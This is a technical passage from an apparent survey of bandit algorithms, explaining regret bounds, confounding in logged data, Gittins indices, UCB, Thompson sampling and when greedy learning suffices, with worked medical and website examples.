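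A policy class can even be infinite. With two arms, the regret bound depends on how many different ways its policies can assign arms to the contexts that arrive. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* measures this with the VC dimension d, a standard measure, and obtains regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, for independent draws. The rate is the same in supervised learning, where the learner sees the reward of both arms.

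EXP4 updates every policy in every round, which is practical for 42 policies but infeasible for all decision trees of a reasonable size. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster* (2014) gets essentially the same regret without listing the policies. It uses an optimisation routine that takes a set of past cases and returns the policy that would have done best on them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it calls this routine about √(AT / ln N) times in total, or roughly 380 times for two arms, a million rounds and a million policies.

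### Reward classes

The other main approach is to restrict the possible reward functions instead of the policies. Foster and Rakhlin assume that the agent has a class F of functions, each of which predicts the reward of every arm in every context, and that the true r(x, a) is in F. This assumption, which they call realizability, is strong, but it allows the agent to be measured against the best of all policies. EXP4 makes no such assumption about rewards, but is measured only against the policies in its class.

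Under realizability, the agent can learn by regression, fitting a function to all the past contexts, arms and rewards. A result for one patient then changes the predictions for others. If F contains a finite number |F| of functions, a standard online method keeps the total squared error of its predictions for the arms the agent plays at most on the order of log|F|, however many contexts there are. With an exploration rule called inverse-gap weighting, a total squared error of E gives regret of order √(ATE), so the regret here is of order √(AT log|F|). With a million candidate functions, the threshold in the two-type example is about 660 patients by the rule of thumb.

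*Beyond UCB* (2020), which introduced the method, points out that the conversion from error to regret does not use the structure of F. Any regression method with a good error guarantee therefore works. In *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, Levy and Mansour (2026) proved the same rate for policy optimisation, a widely used family of methods that adjust the policy itself step by step. For rewards that are linear in d features, algorithms such as LinUCB have regret that depends on d instead of the number of contexts.

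A weaker assumption is that similar contexts have similar rewards. Slivkins considers the case where the context is a number between 0 and 1, such as a patient's rescaled age, and no arm's expected reward changes by more than L per unit of context. The agent can divide the scale into bands and run a separate learner in each. Narrow bands leave each learner little data, while wide bands group patients who need different treatments. For two treatments, L = 1 and 10,000 patients, the losses from these two problems balance at about 17 bands, ignoring constants. With the best number of bands, regret grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T of the other methods.

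### When a relevant context is hidden

Often the learner cannot see something that affects the rewards. If patients of the two types arrive at random and nobody can tell them apart, the learner's choice of treatment cannot depend on the type. In the long run, half the patients on each treatment are type 1, and the observed success rates approach 0.55 and 0.50. The learner still finds the best single arm, but it misses the 0.15 that seeing the context would have added to its success rate.

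The types do not have to arrive at random. Auer and colleagues made no statistical assumptions about how rewards arise. Their EXP3 algorithm picks arms at random, increasingly favouring those that have done well, and its total reward comes close to that of the best single arm over the whole period, even if hidden types come in waves.

Logged data is more dangerous when the original decision-makers saw context that the log does not record. Suppose that doctors, perhaps out of habit, gave treatment A to 10 percent of type 1 patients and 90 percent of type 2 patients. Nine in ten patients on treatment A are then type 2, and its success rate in the log is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. The rate for treatment B is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. A longer log would make these figures more precise but would not correct them. Anyone who relies on them will choose treatment B for everyone and get a success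 rate of 0.50, when treatment A would have given 0.55.

Bottou and colleagues give a real example, from a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones:

| | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
| Less invasive procedure | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The less invasive procedure has a higher success rate overall but a lower one for each size of stone. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because doctors used the less invasive procedure mostly for small stones, which are easier to treat. If both treatments had gone to the same mix of patients, 51 percent of them with small stones, the rates in the table would imply 83 percent success for open surgery and 78 percent for the less invasive procedure, which reverses the actual overall figures.

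By these rates, open surgery is better for both sizes of stone, so stone size has no value as a context in the sense defined above. A doctor who assigned treatments at random could find the better one without considering stone size, but someone working from the log has to take it into account. An agent may therefore need different features to interpret old data than to make good choices.

Bottou and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Bing. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5 percent of pages where the system expected many clicks on the top one, and on 6.2 percent of the other pages. But when the researchers split the pages by the expected click rate of the second advertisement, in both groups users clicked it less often where the system expected many clicks on the top one. The overall figures make a popular advertisement appear to help the one below it, probably because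 people who intend to buy something click more on everything. Bottou and colleagues add that other unknown factors could reverse the conclusion again.

Biased logs also affect learners that use them as a starting point. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) tested bandit algorithms that started from logged data with some relevant features missing. Regret was lowest when no features were missing, but it did not rise steadily with the number missing. A small bias did little harm because the better action still looked better in the log. In the two-type example, the bias is large enough that a greedy learner starting from the log will choose treatment B and never return to treatment A. Its estimate of B's success rate will rise from 0.42 towards 0.50, while its estimate for A stays at 0.35.

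The remedy is to choose at random, at least in part, and to record the probabilities. Slivkins describes the standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, which divides each reward by the probability with which the agent chose that arm. If the doctors chose at random with the probabilities given above, each success of treatment A with a type 1 patient counts ten times, and each success with a type 2 patient about 1.1 times. The estimate for giving treatment A to everyone is then 0.55 on average, which is correct. The log doesn't need to include the patient's type, as long as it includes the probability.

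The probabilities are easy to get wrong. Slivkins mentions systems in which a business rule overrides the algorithm's choice, and the log records the final action with a probability that does not apply to it. Small probabilities also make the estimate noisy, because a few patients get most of the weight. If the doctors had never given treatment A to a type 1 patient, reweighting could not recover its success rate for that group.

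## Why exploration is still needed when the world does not react

A doctor who assigns some treatments at random gives up a little success now for better information later. The earlier result that an agent in a bandit problem can ignore the future assumed that the agent already knows the expected rewards. An agent that still has to learn them needs to consider the future, because its actions change its beliefs, which carry over to later decisions.

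### Two patients and an untested drug

Suppose a doctor will treat two patients with the same condition, one after the other. An established drug works with probability 0.55. A new drug works with an unknown probability, and the doctor considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This belief is the distribution Beta(1, 1). A belief Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

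The new drug's expected success rate is 0.5, so a myopic doctor gives both patients the established drug and expects 1.10 successes. Suppose instead that she tries the new drug on the first patient. If it works, her estimate rises to 2/3 and she uses it again. If it fails, her estimate falls to 1/3 and she goes back to the established drug. She then expects

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.667 + 0.55) ≈ 1.108 successes.

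Trying the new drug lowers the first patient's chance of success by 0.05. Half the time it raises the second patient's chance by 0.667 − 0.55 = 0.117, an average gain of about 0.058. This gain exists only because she can choose the second drug after seeing the first result. Her estimate for the new drug does not change on average, since it is equally likely to become 2/3 or 1/3, which average 1/2, so the new drug would not be worth trying if she had to choose both drugs in advance.

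The trial is worthwhile if the established drug's success rate is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With three patients, the break-even rate is 0.591. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) reports break-even rates of 0.81 with 40 patients left to treat and 0.86 with 80. With only one patient left, the break-even rate is 0.5, and the myopic choice is correct.

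### Beliefs as states

The doctor's problem is an MDP whose state is her belief state b. Let m(b, a) be the expected reward of arm a under that belief, and let b′ be the belief after the next result. The Bellman equation is then

Q(b, a) = m(b, a) + γ E[V(b′) | b, a].

This equation has the same form as the one for a general MDP. The future term no longer cancels, because the new belief depends on which arm the agent plays. Giving the established drug leaves her belief at Beta(1, 1), while giving the new one moves it to Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2).

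Under full feedback, the term would cancel again. If the doctor could see how the new drug would have worked on the first patient while giving the established one, she would learn the same thing whichever she chose. She would then choose the drug with the better expected result for each patient and expect 0.55 + 0.608 = 1.158 successes. Foster and Rakhlin likewise argue that greedy learners fail because feedback is partial, not because decisions come in sequence.

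In the belief MDP, the agent knows all the transition probabilities from its prior and Bayes' rule. It therefore needs no separate instruction to explore. As Murphy notes, maximising expected reward over its beliefs produces the best amount of exploration for that prior.

The difficulty is the number of belief states. For Bernoulli arms, whose rewards are 0 or 1, a belief state is a count of successes and failures for each arm. Villar and colleagues consider three arms and a discount factor of 0.9, for which calculating 100 rounds ahead gives four-figure accuracy. By their formula, solving the Bellman equation by working backwards takes about 1.1 billion evaluations. This number grows steeply with each additional arm.

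### The Gittins index

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) recount that a colleague asked a well-known researcher how he would react if he heard that someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. He replied that it "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved". But John Gittins and David Jones had found an exact solution for an important case, published in 1974.

Their method examines one arm at a time. Imagine that the only alternative to an arm is another that pays a known amount λ in every round. The Gittins index of the arm is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price still worth paying to be allowed to go on playing. As a formula,

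G(b) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where τ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, based on the results so far, that allows at least one play. In the example with two patients and no discounting, the best rule is to stop after a failure. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833 over an expected 1.5 plays, and the ratio is 0.556, the break-even rate found above.

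The optimal policy is to play the arm with the highest index in every round. This rule is greedy, but the index already includes the value of learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues give Beta(1, 1) an index of 0.87. An agent with a horizon of about 100 steps should therefore pass up an arm with a known success rate of 0.86 to try one it expects to succeed half the time, since it can drop the new arm after a few failures.

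The agent should sometimes play an arm with a lower mean because it knows less about that arm. For example, an arm at Beta(2, 3) has a mean of 0.4 and an index of 0.673, while one at Beta(6, 6) has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.650, so the agent should play the first. In a trial of fixed length, the first arm still has the higher finite-horizon index with 80 patients left, but by 40 the second arm's index is slightly higher.

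The same table of indices works for any number of arms. In the example with 100 rounds, computing the table takes about 4,900 evaluations instead of 1.1 billion.

Looking one step ahead cannot replace the index. Scully and Terenin show this with a search problem in which the agent pays 1 to open a box and keeps only one prize at the end. It already has a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should open box 1, which has an expected improvement of 1.0 after the fee, compared with 0.6 for box 2. But the agent can open the other box if the first one it opens is empty, so starting with box 2 has an expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. The indices, 13 for box 2 and 12 for box 1, correctly rank box 2 first.

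### What the theorem requires

The Gittins rule is optimal if the agent plays one arm at a time, unplayed arms do not change, and the agent discounts geometrically over an infinite horizon. The beliefs about different arms must also be independent, as *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* states. Scully and Terenin extend the result to undiscounted problems that are certain to end, such as the search among boxes, but call the theorem "rather fragile".

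An exchange argument shows where the conditions matter. Take two blocks of plays, one on arm A and one on arm B, that last n and k rounds and have discounted rewards R_A and R_B when measured from their own starts. Playing A first earns R_A + γⁿR_B, and playing B first earns R_B + γᵏR_A. So A should go first if

R_A / (1 − γⁿ) > R_B / (1 − γᵏ).

Each side depends on only one arm and equals the ratio that defines the index, up to a constant factor. The argument requires frozen arms, because B must yield the same R_B after a delay. It also requires geometric discounting, because a delay must shrink all of B's rewards by the same factor.

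The second condition fails when the number of rounds is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a two-arm example in which the finite-horizon version of the rule sometimes chooses the wrong arm. The loss seems small in practice, since the rule was almost indistinguishable from the optimal policy in tests with two arms and short horizons.

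Changing contexts break the first condition. An arm's value depends on the current context, which changes whether or not the agent plays that arm. All arms also share the same context, so they no longer evolve independently. Suppose the doctor's first patient is old, and results for old patients carry no information about young ones. If the second patient is old with probability q, trying the new drug on the first patient changes the expected total by 0.058q − 0.05. The trial is worthwhile only if q exceeds 6/7. The doctor therefore has to consider which patients will come next, and an index for the drug alone cannot include that.

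Murphy states that these optimal methods do not extend to contextual bandits, and that solving the exact problem there is provably intractable. Scully and Terenin argue that the underlying idea of comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one is still useful where the theorem does not hold. One of their examples is Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. In this setting the rewards of different options are correlated, but an index rule still performs well.

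### Upper confidence bounds

The most widely used algorithms replace the value of information with a simpler quantity instead of solving the belief MDP. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces part of this work to Gittins, whose result drew attention to rules that give each arm a score and play the arm with the highest score. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes upper confidence bounds as an efficient approximation to Gittins's policy.

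An upper confidence bound, or UCB, is the highest expected reward that is still plausible for an arm given its results so far. UCB1 calculates it in round t as

U_a = average reward of arm a + √(2 ln t / n_a),

where n_a is the number of times the agent has played arm a. It plays the arm with the largest U_a, observes the reward, and recalculates.

The website described earlier had shown each of three articles 20 times and recorded a single click, on the recipe. A greedy learner shows the recipe from then on. UCB1 also shows the recipe first, because all three articles have the same bonus of 0.64 and the recipe's click raises its bound to 0.69. But if the next four visitors don't click on it, its bound falls to 0.630. The bounds of the other two rise to 0.645, because t has grown and their counts have not, so the site tries one of them again.

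Foster and Rakhlin prove in two steps that this kind of rule works. Suppose every true mean lies within its confidence interval. The best arm's mean is then no higher than its upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the arm the agent plays. The loss in that round is therefore at most the width of the played arm's interval. An arm with a wide interval can cause a large loss, but playing it narrows the interval. Since the width shrinks as 1/√n_a, adding the widths over T rounds and A arms gives regret of order √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor.

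That bound covers the worst case. If Δ_a is the difference between the best arm's expected reward and arm a's, the regret is also at most of order Σ (ln T)/Δ_a, summed over the inferior arms, so for any fixed set of arms it grows only logarithmically with T. The two bounds are compatible because the worst-case gaps shrink as T grows.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 calculation leads to a different rule. The agent keeps a belief about each arm, draws one plausible value at random from each belief, and plays the arm with the highest draw. It then updates its belief about that arm with the result. The probability that the agent plays an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best, given what the agent knows.

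If each article on the website starts at Beta(1, 1), the recipe is now at Beta(2, 20) and the others are at Beta(1, 21). The recipe has the highest draw 62 percent of the time, and each of the others has it 19 percent of the time. As results accumulate, the draws settle near the true rates and the site experiments less.

Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over the prior, by √(AT ln A). Their proof links the expected loss in a round to the information the agent gains from it. The agent starts with limited uncertainty about which arm is best, so it cannot keep making choices with high expected loss without learning which arm that is.

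Thompson sampling does not account for how many rounds remain. With two patients, it gives the first one the new drug with probability 0.45, the chance that the new drug is better than the established one. Over both patients, it yields about 1.074 expected successes, less than the 1.10 from never experimenting. Its guarantees apply to long runs, in which the reward lost in early trials is small compared with what the agent gains from them.

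Villar and colleagues compared several rules in simulated trials of 148 patients, with success rates of 0.3 for the control and 0.5 for the new treatment. They ran each rule 10,000 times. Their version of Thompson sampling is more cautious than the standard one and assigns treatments almost equally at the start.

| Rule | Average successes | Standard deviation | Chance of detecting the better treatment |
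| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 6.0 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 6.6 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 6.6 | 80% |
| Greedy | 67.8 | 12.0 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 7.1 | 36% |
| Finite-horizon index | 70.7 | 8.2 | 28% |

A doctor who knew the better treatment would expect 74 successes. The index rules come close to that, but they leave little evidence to convince anyone else. The Gittins rule, for example, gave the control to only 19 patients on average. In these short trials, the greedy rule averaged more successes than Thompson sampling or the upper confidence bound, but its results varied almost twice as much from trial to trial.

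### How much exploration is unavoidable

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often any good algorithm must play each inferior arm. For Bernoulli arms with success rates p_a and best rate p*, the expected number of plays of an inferior arm must eventually be at least about

n_a ≥ ln T / KL(p_a, p*), where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. Multiplying each n_a by the gap Δ_a and adding the results gives a lower bound on the regret.

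The proof compares the true situation with one in which arm a is slightly better than the best arm and everything else is the same. Only plays of arm a can distinguish the two, and each play provides KL(p_a, p*) of evidence on average. To reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1/T, the agent needs about ln T of evidence in total.

The website's click rates are 5, 4 and 2 percent. Over a million visitors, the formula requires about 12,300 showings of the recipe and 1,100 of the political column, which lose about 157 clicks out of 50,000. Exploration never stops, but it becomes steadily rarer, so ten times as many visitors would lose only about 26 more clicks.

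UCB1 explores much more than this because its bonus allows for the most variable rewards possible between 0 and 1, and clicks at these rates vary far less. After a million visitors, the three upper bounds are equal when the site has shown the recipe roughly 113,000 times and the column 22,000 times, losing about 1,800 clicks. KL-UCB, a refined version, calculates its bounds from the divergence itself. Both KL-UCB and Thompson sampling attain the Lai–Robbins bound for Bernoulli rewards.

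The lower bound applies only to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms' success rates. This excludes a site that always shows football and happens to be right, as well as the Gittins rule with a fixed discount factor. For example, a doctor using the Gittins rule with a discount factor of 0.99 might choose between a drug with a known success rate of 0.55 and a new drug with a Beta(1, 1) prior. If the new drug fails on its first three patients, its index falls to 0.47 and she drops it for good. A drug that works 70 percent of the time has a 2.7 percent chance of being dropped this way. The doctor accepts that risk because patients far in the future count for almost nothing, but an agent that measures its regret over an unlimited number of rounds cannot.

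### Exploring across contexts

With a few recurring contexts, the agent can run a separate copy of either algorithm in each. When contexts rarely repeat, it has to estimate its uncertainty about cases it has never seen. LinUCB does this for linear rewards, θ · φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) lists the d features of arm a in context x and θ the unknown weights. It plays the arm with the largest value of

θ̂ · φ(x, a) + c √(φ(x, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, a)),

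where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of θ, c sets the confidence level, and Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past rounds. The square root takes the place of 1/√n_a. It is small if the agent has often tried similar combinations, and large if the present one is unlike anything in its data.

Suppose there is a single drug with φ = (1, x), where x is the patient's age rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the doctor has given it to 20 patients, all middle-aged (x = 0). Then Σ has diagonal entries 21 and 1, and the square root is 0.22 for another middle-aged patient but 1.02 for the oldest. If ten of the patients had instead been the youngest possible and ten the oldest, the square root would be 0.31 at either extreme and still 0.22 for a middle-aged patient, even though the doctor had treated nobody of that age. LinUCB has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, however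 many arms there are.

Linear Thompson sampling uses the same matrix. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and covariance σ²I, the belief after each round is also normal. The agent draws

θ̃ ~ N(θ̂, σ²Σ⁻¹), with θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ Σᵢ rᵢφᵢ,

and plays the arm with the largest θ̃ · φ(x, a). The sum in θ̂ runs over past rounds. The predicted reward then varies from draw to draw with standard deviation σ√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), so the quantity that LinUCB adds as a bonus sets the amount of randomness here. Murphy illustrates the method with three arms whose rewards change smoothly with time, which he includes in the context. The algorithm begins with the arm that is better at first and switches as another overtakes it.

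Optimism can fail when rewards are not linear. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with N contexts in which a good arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and a bad arm always gives 0. The agent also considers N alternatives possible, each with a different context as an exception where the good arm gives 0 and the bad arm gives 1. Whenever a new context arrives, it might be the exception, so an optimistic algorithm plays the bad arm and loses 1/2. With 1,000 contexts, it loses 500 in total. These trials are unnecessary, because playing the good arm would also have shown whether the context was the exception.

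Inverse-gap weighting avoids this problem because it needs no confidence bounds. The agent predicts the reward f̂(x, a) of every arm by any regression method. If â is the arm with the highest prediction, it plays each arm with probability

p(a) = 1 / (λ + 2κ[f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a)]),

where κ controls how strongly it favours the leader and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two arms and κ = 100, the agent plays the weaker arm 9 percent of the time if the predictions are 0.55 and 0.50, but only 1.2 percent of the time if they are 0.8 and 0.4.

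An arm that seems worse by g gets a probability of at most 1/(2κg), so trying it costs at most 1/(2κ) per round in expected reward, by the agent's own estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the agent's choices produce data that help to correct them. Foster and Rakhlin show that the expected loss in a round is at most

A/κ + κ × (expected squared error of the prediction for the arm played).

Summing over all rounds and choosing the best κ gives the earlier √(AT log|F|) rate. A simpler rule, ε-greedy, plays a random arm in a fixed share ε of rounds and the arm with the best results so far in the rest. Its random plays test clearly worse arms as often as nearly best ones, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). For two arms and a million rounds, ignoring other factors, √(AT) is about 1,400, while the corresponding rate for ε-greedy, A^(1/3)T^(2/3), is about 12,600.

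### No route to plan

The agent in a bandit problem has to learn how much reward each action gives, but it can try any action in any round without first taking other actions to reach a particular state. By contrast, a website that wants to know how readers behave after a month of long reports has to show them long reports for a month. If its choices did not affect future visits, it could test any article on the next visitor.

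This is why a bonus or a single random draw is enough to guide exploration in a bandit. The agent adjusts its reward estimates and picks the action with the highest one. In an MDP, it has to carry the same adjustments through the Bellman equation, because the uncertain part may lie several steps ahead. Murphy describes UCRL2, which computes confidence intervals for all the rewards and transition probabilities, then solves the most favourable MDP consistent with them. The corresponding version of Thompson sampling draws an entire MDP at random, solves it, and follows the solution for an episode.

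Getting information in a bandit problem can still require giving up reward. Suppose one arm gives no reward but reveals which of the others is best. Neither upper confidence bounds nor Thompson sampling would choose it, because it is certainly not the best arm, although using it once could save many trials. Working out its value requires planning over how beliefs would change, but the arm is available immediately.

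The agent cannot choose its contexts either. A doctor who is unsure how to treat a rare type of patient can only wait for one to arrive. Until then, her uncertainty harms no one, because it affects only patients of that type.

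## When a learner can skip deliberate exploration

Suppose two arms succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. A greedy learner tries each once, then always picks the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. The learner then picks the worse arm forever and loses an average of 0.1 successes per round. Both first trials fail with probability 0.2 as well. If the learner breaks ties at random, it then keeps choosing whichever arm succeeds first, which is the worse arm with probability 0.5/1.1, or about 45 percent. Together, these two cases trap the learner on the worse arm at least 29 percent of the time, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

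Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling avoid the trap by sometimes playing arms that look worse. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, give several reasons to avoid this. Exploration gives today's user an option that looks worse in order to benefit later users, which may be unethical in medicine. It also makes a system harder to build. And sometimes nobody is in a position to explore. For example, shoppers who read all the earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best behave, as a group, like a greedy learner.

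### What playing one arm reveals about the others

The greedy learner keeps choosing the worse arm because that arm's results give it no information about the better arm. This changes if the learner is given the sum of the two success rates, 1.1, and uses it to fit both rates to its results by least squares. If the better arm has failed its only trial and the worse arm has succeeded in 6 of 12, the best fit is 0.554 for the better arm and 0.546 for the worse one, so the learner switches to the better arm.

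Now suppose the learner knows instead that one arm's success rate is exactly 0.5 and that the other's is either 0.6 or 0.4, and that the true rate is 0.6. The learner drops the better arm for good as soon as that arm's failures outnumber its successes, which eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Further plays of the 0.5 arm cannot correct the mistake, because both possibilities predict the same results for it.

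Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) turned this difference into a general criterion in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. The learner knows a class of possible reward functions that includes the true one. A problem is "self-identifiable" if learning the exact expected reward of any inferior arm would be enough, given that class, to show that the arm is inferior. When the rates add up to 1.1, the problem is self-identifiable because a rate of 0.5 for one arm implies 0.6 for the other. The second example is not self-identifiable, because an arm with a rate of 0.5 could still be the best if the other arm's rate were 0.4. Slivkins and colleagues call this false possibility a decoy because it matches the inferior arm's true expected reward but makes that arm look best.

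For finite classes, a greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically in self-identifiable problems, whatever data it starts with. If the problem has a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, the learner has a positive probability of playing the decoy's arm forever. That probability may be tiny, since the lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of arms. A problem can therefore be classified as a failure for greedy learning even if a greedy learner would rarely get stuck this way.

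The positive half of the result is also weak evidence for greedy learning in particular, because any algorithm succeeds in a self-identifiable problem if it stops playing an arm once it has enough data to know that the arm is inferior.

Without contexts, self-identifiable problems are rare. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all problems in which rewards are a linear or polynomial function of the arm, or in which the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. With contexts, a decoy must match the true rewards of an inferior policy in every context. If rewards are linear and the contexts vary enough, no decoy exists. If the learner knows only that similar contexts have similar rewards, decoys still exist in almost all cases.

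### When varied contexts do the exploring

Suppose a doctor has two drugs and sees each patient's age x, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The benefit of each drug is an unknown slope times x, so one drug is better for older patients and the other for younger ones. A greedy doctor gives each patient the drug with the higher estimated benefit. Even if she starts out wrong about which drug suits which age group, half of her patients get each drug, so she learns both slopes and corrects her mistake without ever choosing the drug that looks worse for a patient.

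Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, found a general condition under which this works. The context is a vector X, and the expected reward of arm i is X · βᵢ for an unknown vector βᵢ. With two arms, a greedy learner plays arm 1 when X · u > 0, where u is the difference between its two estimates. Each arm therefore gets the contexts on one side of a dividing plane through the origin. The condition, which they call covariate diversity, is that for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

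E[X Xᵀ · 1{X · u ≥ 0}]

is at least some λ₀ > 0. The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue measures how much the contexts on that side vary in the direction where they vary least. So wherever the learner's current estimates place the plane, both arms get contexts that vary in every direction. In the doctor's case, the matrix is the single number E[x² · 1{xu ≥ 0}], which is 1/6 for any nonzero u.

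The condition holds, for example, when contexts are spread evenly over a region around the origin, when they follow a truncated normal distribution centred there, or when their features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

With two arms and this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret is of order log T. Each arm's data grow in proportion to the number of rounds t, in every direction, so the estimation errors shrink as 1/√t. The learner then picks the wrong arm only when the two expected rewards differ by about 1/√t or less. A further assumption limits how often contexts produce such small differences, making their probability also of order 1/√t. Multiplying this probability by the size of the difference gives an expected loss of about 1/t in round t, and these losses add up to about log T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in this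 setting. However, the constant in the bound is proportional to 1/λ₀², so the guarantee is weak if the contexts barely vary in some direction.

The condition fails when the model includes an intercept. Suppose each drug also has a constant benefit, so the context is (1, x). The doctor may come to believe that one drug is better at every age, so no patient gets the other. The two arms at the start of this section are the extreme case, in which the constant 1 is the only feature.

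The argument also fails with three arms, because an arm must then look better than two others at once, and there may be no contexts in which it does. Without covariate diversity, or with more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues can show only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability. Their bound on that probability improves with more initial trials and worsens with more noise or more arms.

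### Testing for enough variety

*RIE-Greedy* (2026) points out that whether contexts vary enough is hard to verify in practice. Greedy-First, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, checks this while it learns. It acts greedily for t₀ rounds, then in every round computes each arm's sum of X Xᵀ over the contexts that arm has received. If the smallest eigenvalue of any arm's sum is below λ₀t/4, it switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret is of order log T even without covariate diversity, under assumptions that exploring algorithms commonly need.

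With two arms and covariate diversity, Greedy-First probably never switches. For the doctor with two slopes, the probability of a switch is at most 480 · e^(−t₀/240), so guaranteeing a 95 percent chance of staying greedy requires t₀ of about 2,200 patients. This figure is very cautious, because each drug's sum grows by 1/6 per patient on average, four times as fast as the threshold.

The test uses only the contexts each arm has received, not the rewards. In the two-arm example from the start of this section, each arm's sum is the number of times the learner has played it. An abandoned arm's sum stops growing, so the algorithm eventually switches, whether that arm is the better or the worse one. Bastani and colleagues see the alarm as a useful moment for a person to decide whether to test the neglected arm on random cases or discard it.

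The user must also supply λ₀, which is usually unknown. They suggest estimating it from the first t₀ rounds, and switching at once if the estimate is zero.

### Small random variations

In the model behind LinUCB, each arm has its own features and all the arms share the unknown weights θ, so the learner can learn about the other arms by playing any one of them, provided the features vary. Suppose the better arm always has features (0, 1), the worse arm always has (1, 0), and θ = (0.5, 0.6). A learner that plays the worse arm learns only the first weight and can get stuck as before. But if random noise shifts the worse arm's features slightly in each round, its rewards also carry some information about the second weight.

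This information accumulates slowly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the features and 0.5 in the rewards. Estimating the second weight to within about 0.05 then takes roughly 10,000 plays of the worse arm, compared with 100 plays of the better arm.

Kannan and colleagues studied greedy learning using smoothed analysis, an idea from work on the simplex method for linear programming. The simplex method is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average once their numbers are slightly perturbed. Kannan and colleagues similarly let an adversary choose the features and then added normal noise. According to Raghavan and colleagues, this analysis gave expected regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case rate.

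Raghavan and colleagues showed that greedy learning matches the regret of any other algorithm on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds when the original features are drawn from a fixed distribution, regret is averaged over a prior for θ, and the greedy learner updates its estimates in small batches. The proof shows that the data from t greedy rounds are enough to simulate any other algorithm for t/Y rounds, where Y depends on the problem. The greedy learner therefore has at least as much information in round t as the other algorithm would have in round t/Y, and it uses that information to make the best immediate choice.

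If each arm gets independent noise, regret is at most of order A^(2/3)T^(1/3) for A arms, up to logarithmic factors. For two arms and a million rounds, this expression is about 160, compared with 1,400 for √(AT). If all arms get identical noise, no algorithm can guarantee a rate much better than √T, because the noise leaves the difference between two arms' features unchanged and the arms can remain nearly tied in every round.

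The randomness can also come from the learner's own objective. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies learners whose objective includes a penalty for departing from a random reference policy. The best policy under this objective plays each arm with probability proportional to p₀(a) · e^(r̂(a)/w), where p₀(a) is the reference probability, r̂(a) is the estimated reward and w is the weight of the penalty.

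Suppose the reference policy picks between two arms at random, and the learner's estimates are 0 for the better arm and 0.5 for the worse one. With w = 0.5, the learner still plays the better arm 27 percent of the time and soon finds its mistake. With w = 0.1, it plays that arm only 0.7 percent of the time. The paper's regret bounds show the same pattern. Greedy sampling suffices when the penalty is strong, but extra exploration can improve the guarantee when the penalty is weak. However, a strong penalty reduces reward even after the learner's estimates are correct. With correct estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner with w = 0.5 still plays the worse arm 45 percent of the time, which is optimal only if staying close to the reference policy is itself a goal.

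### Greedy learners on more than 500 datasets

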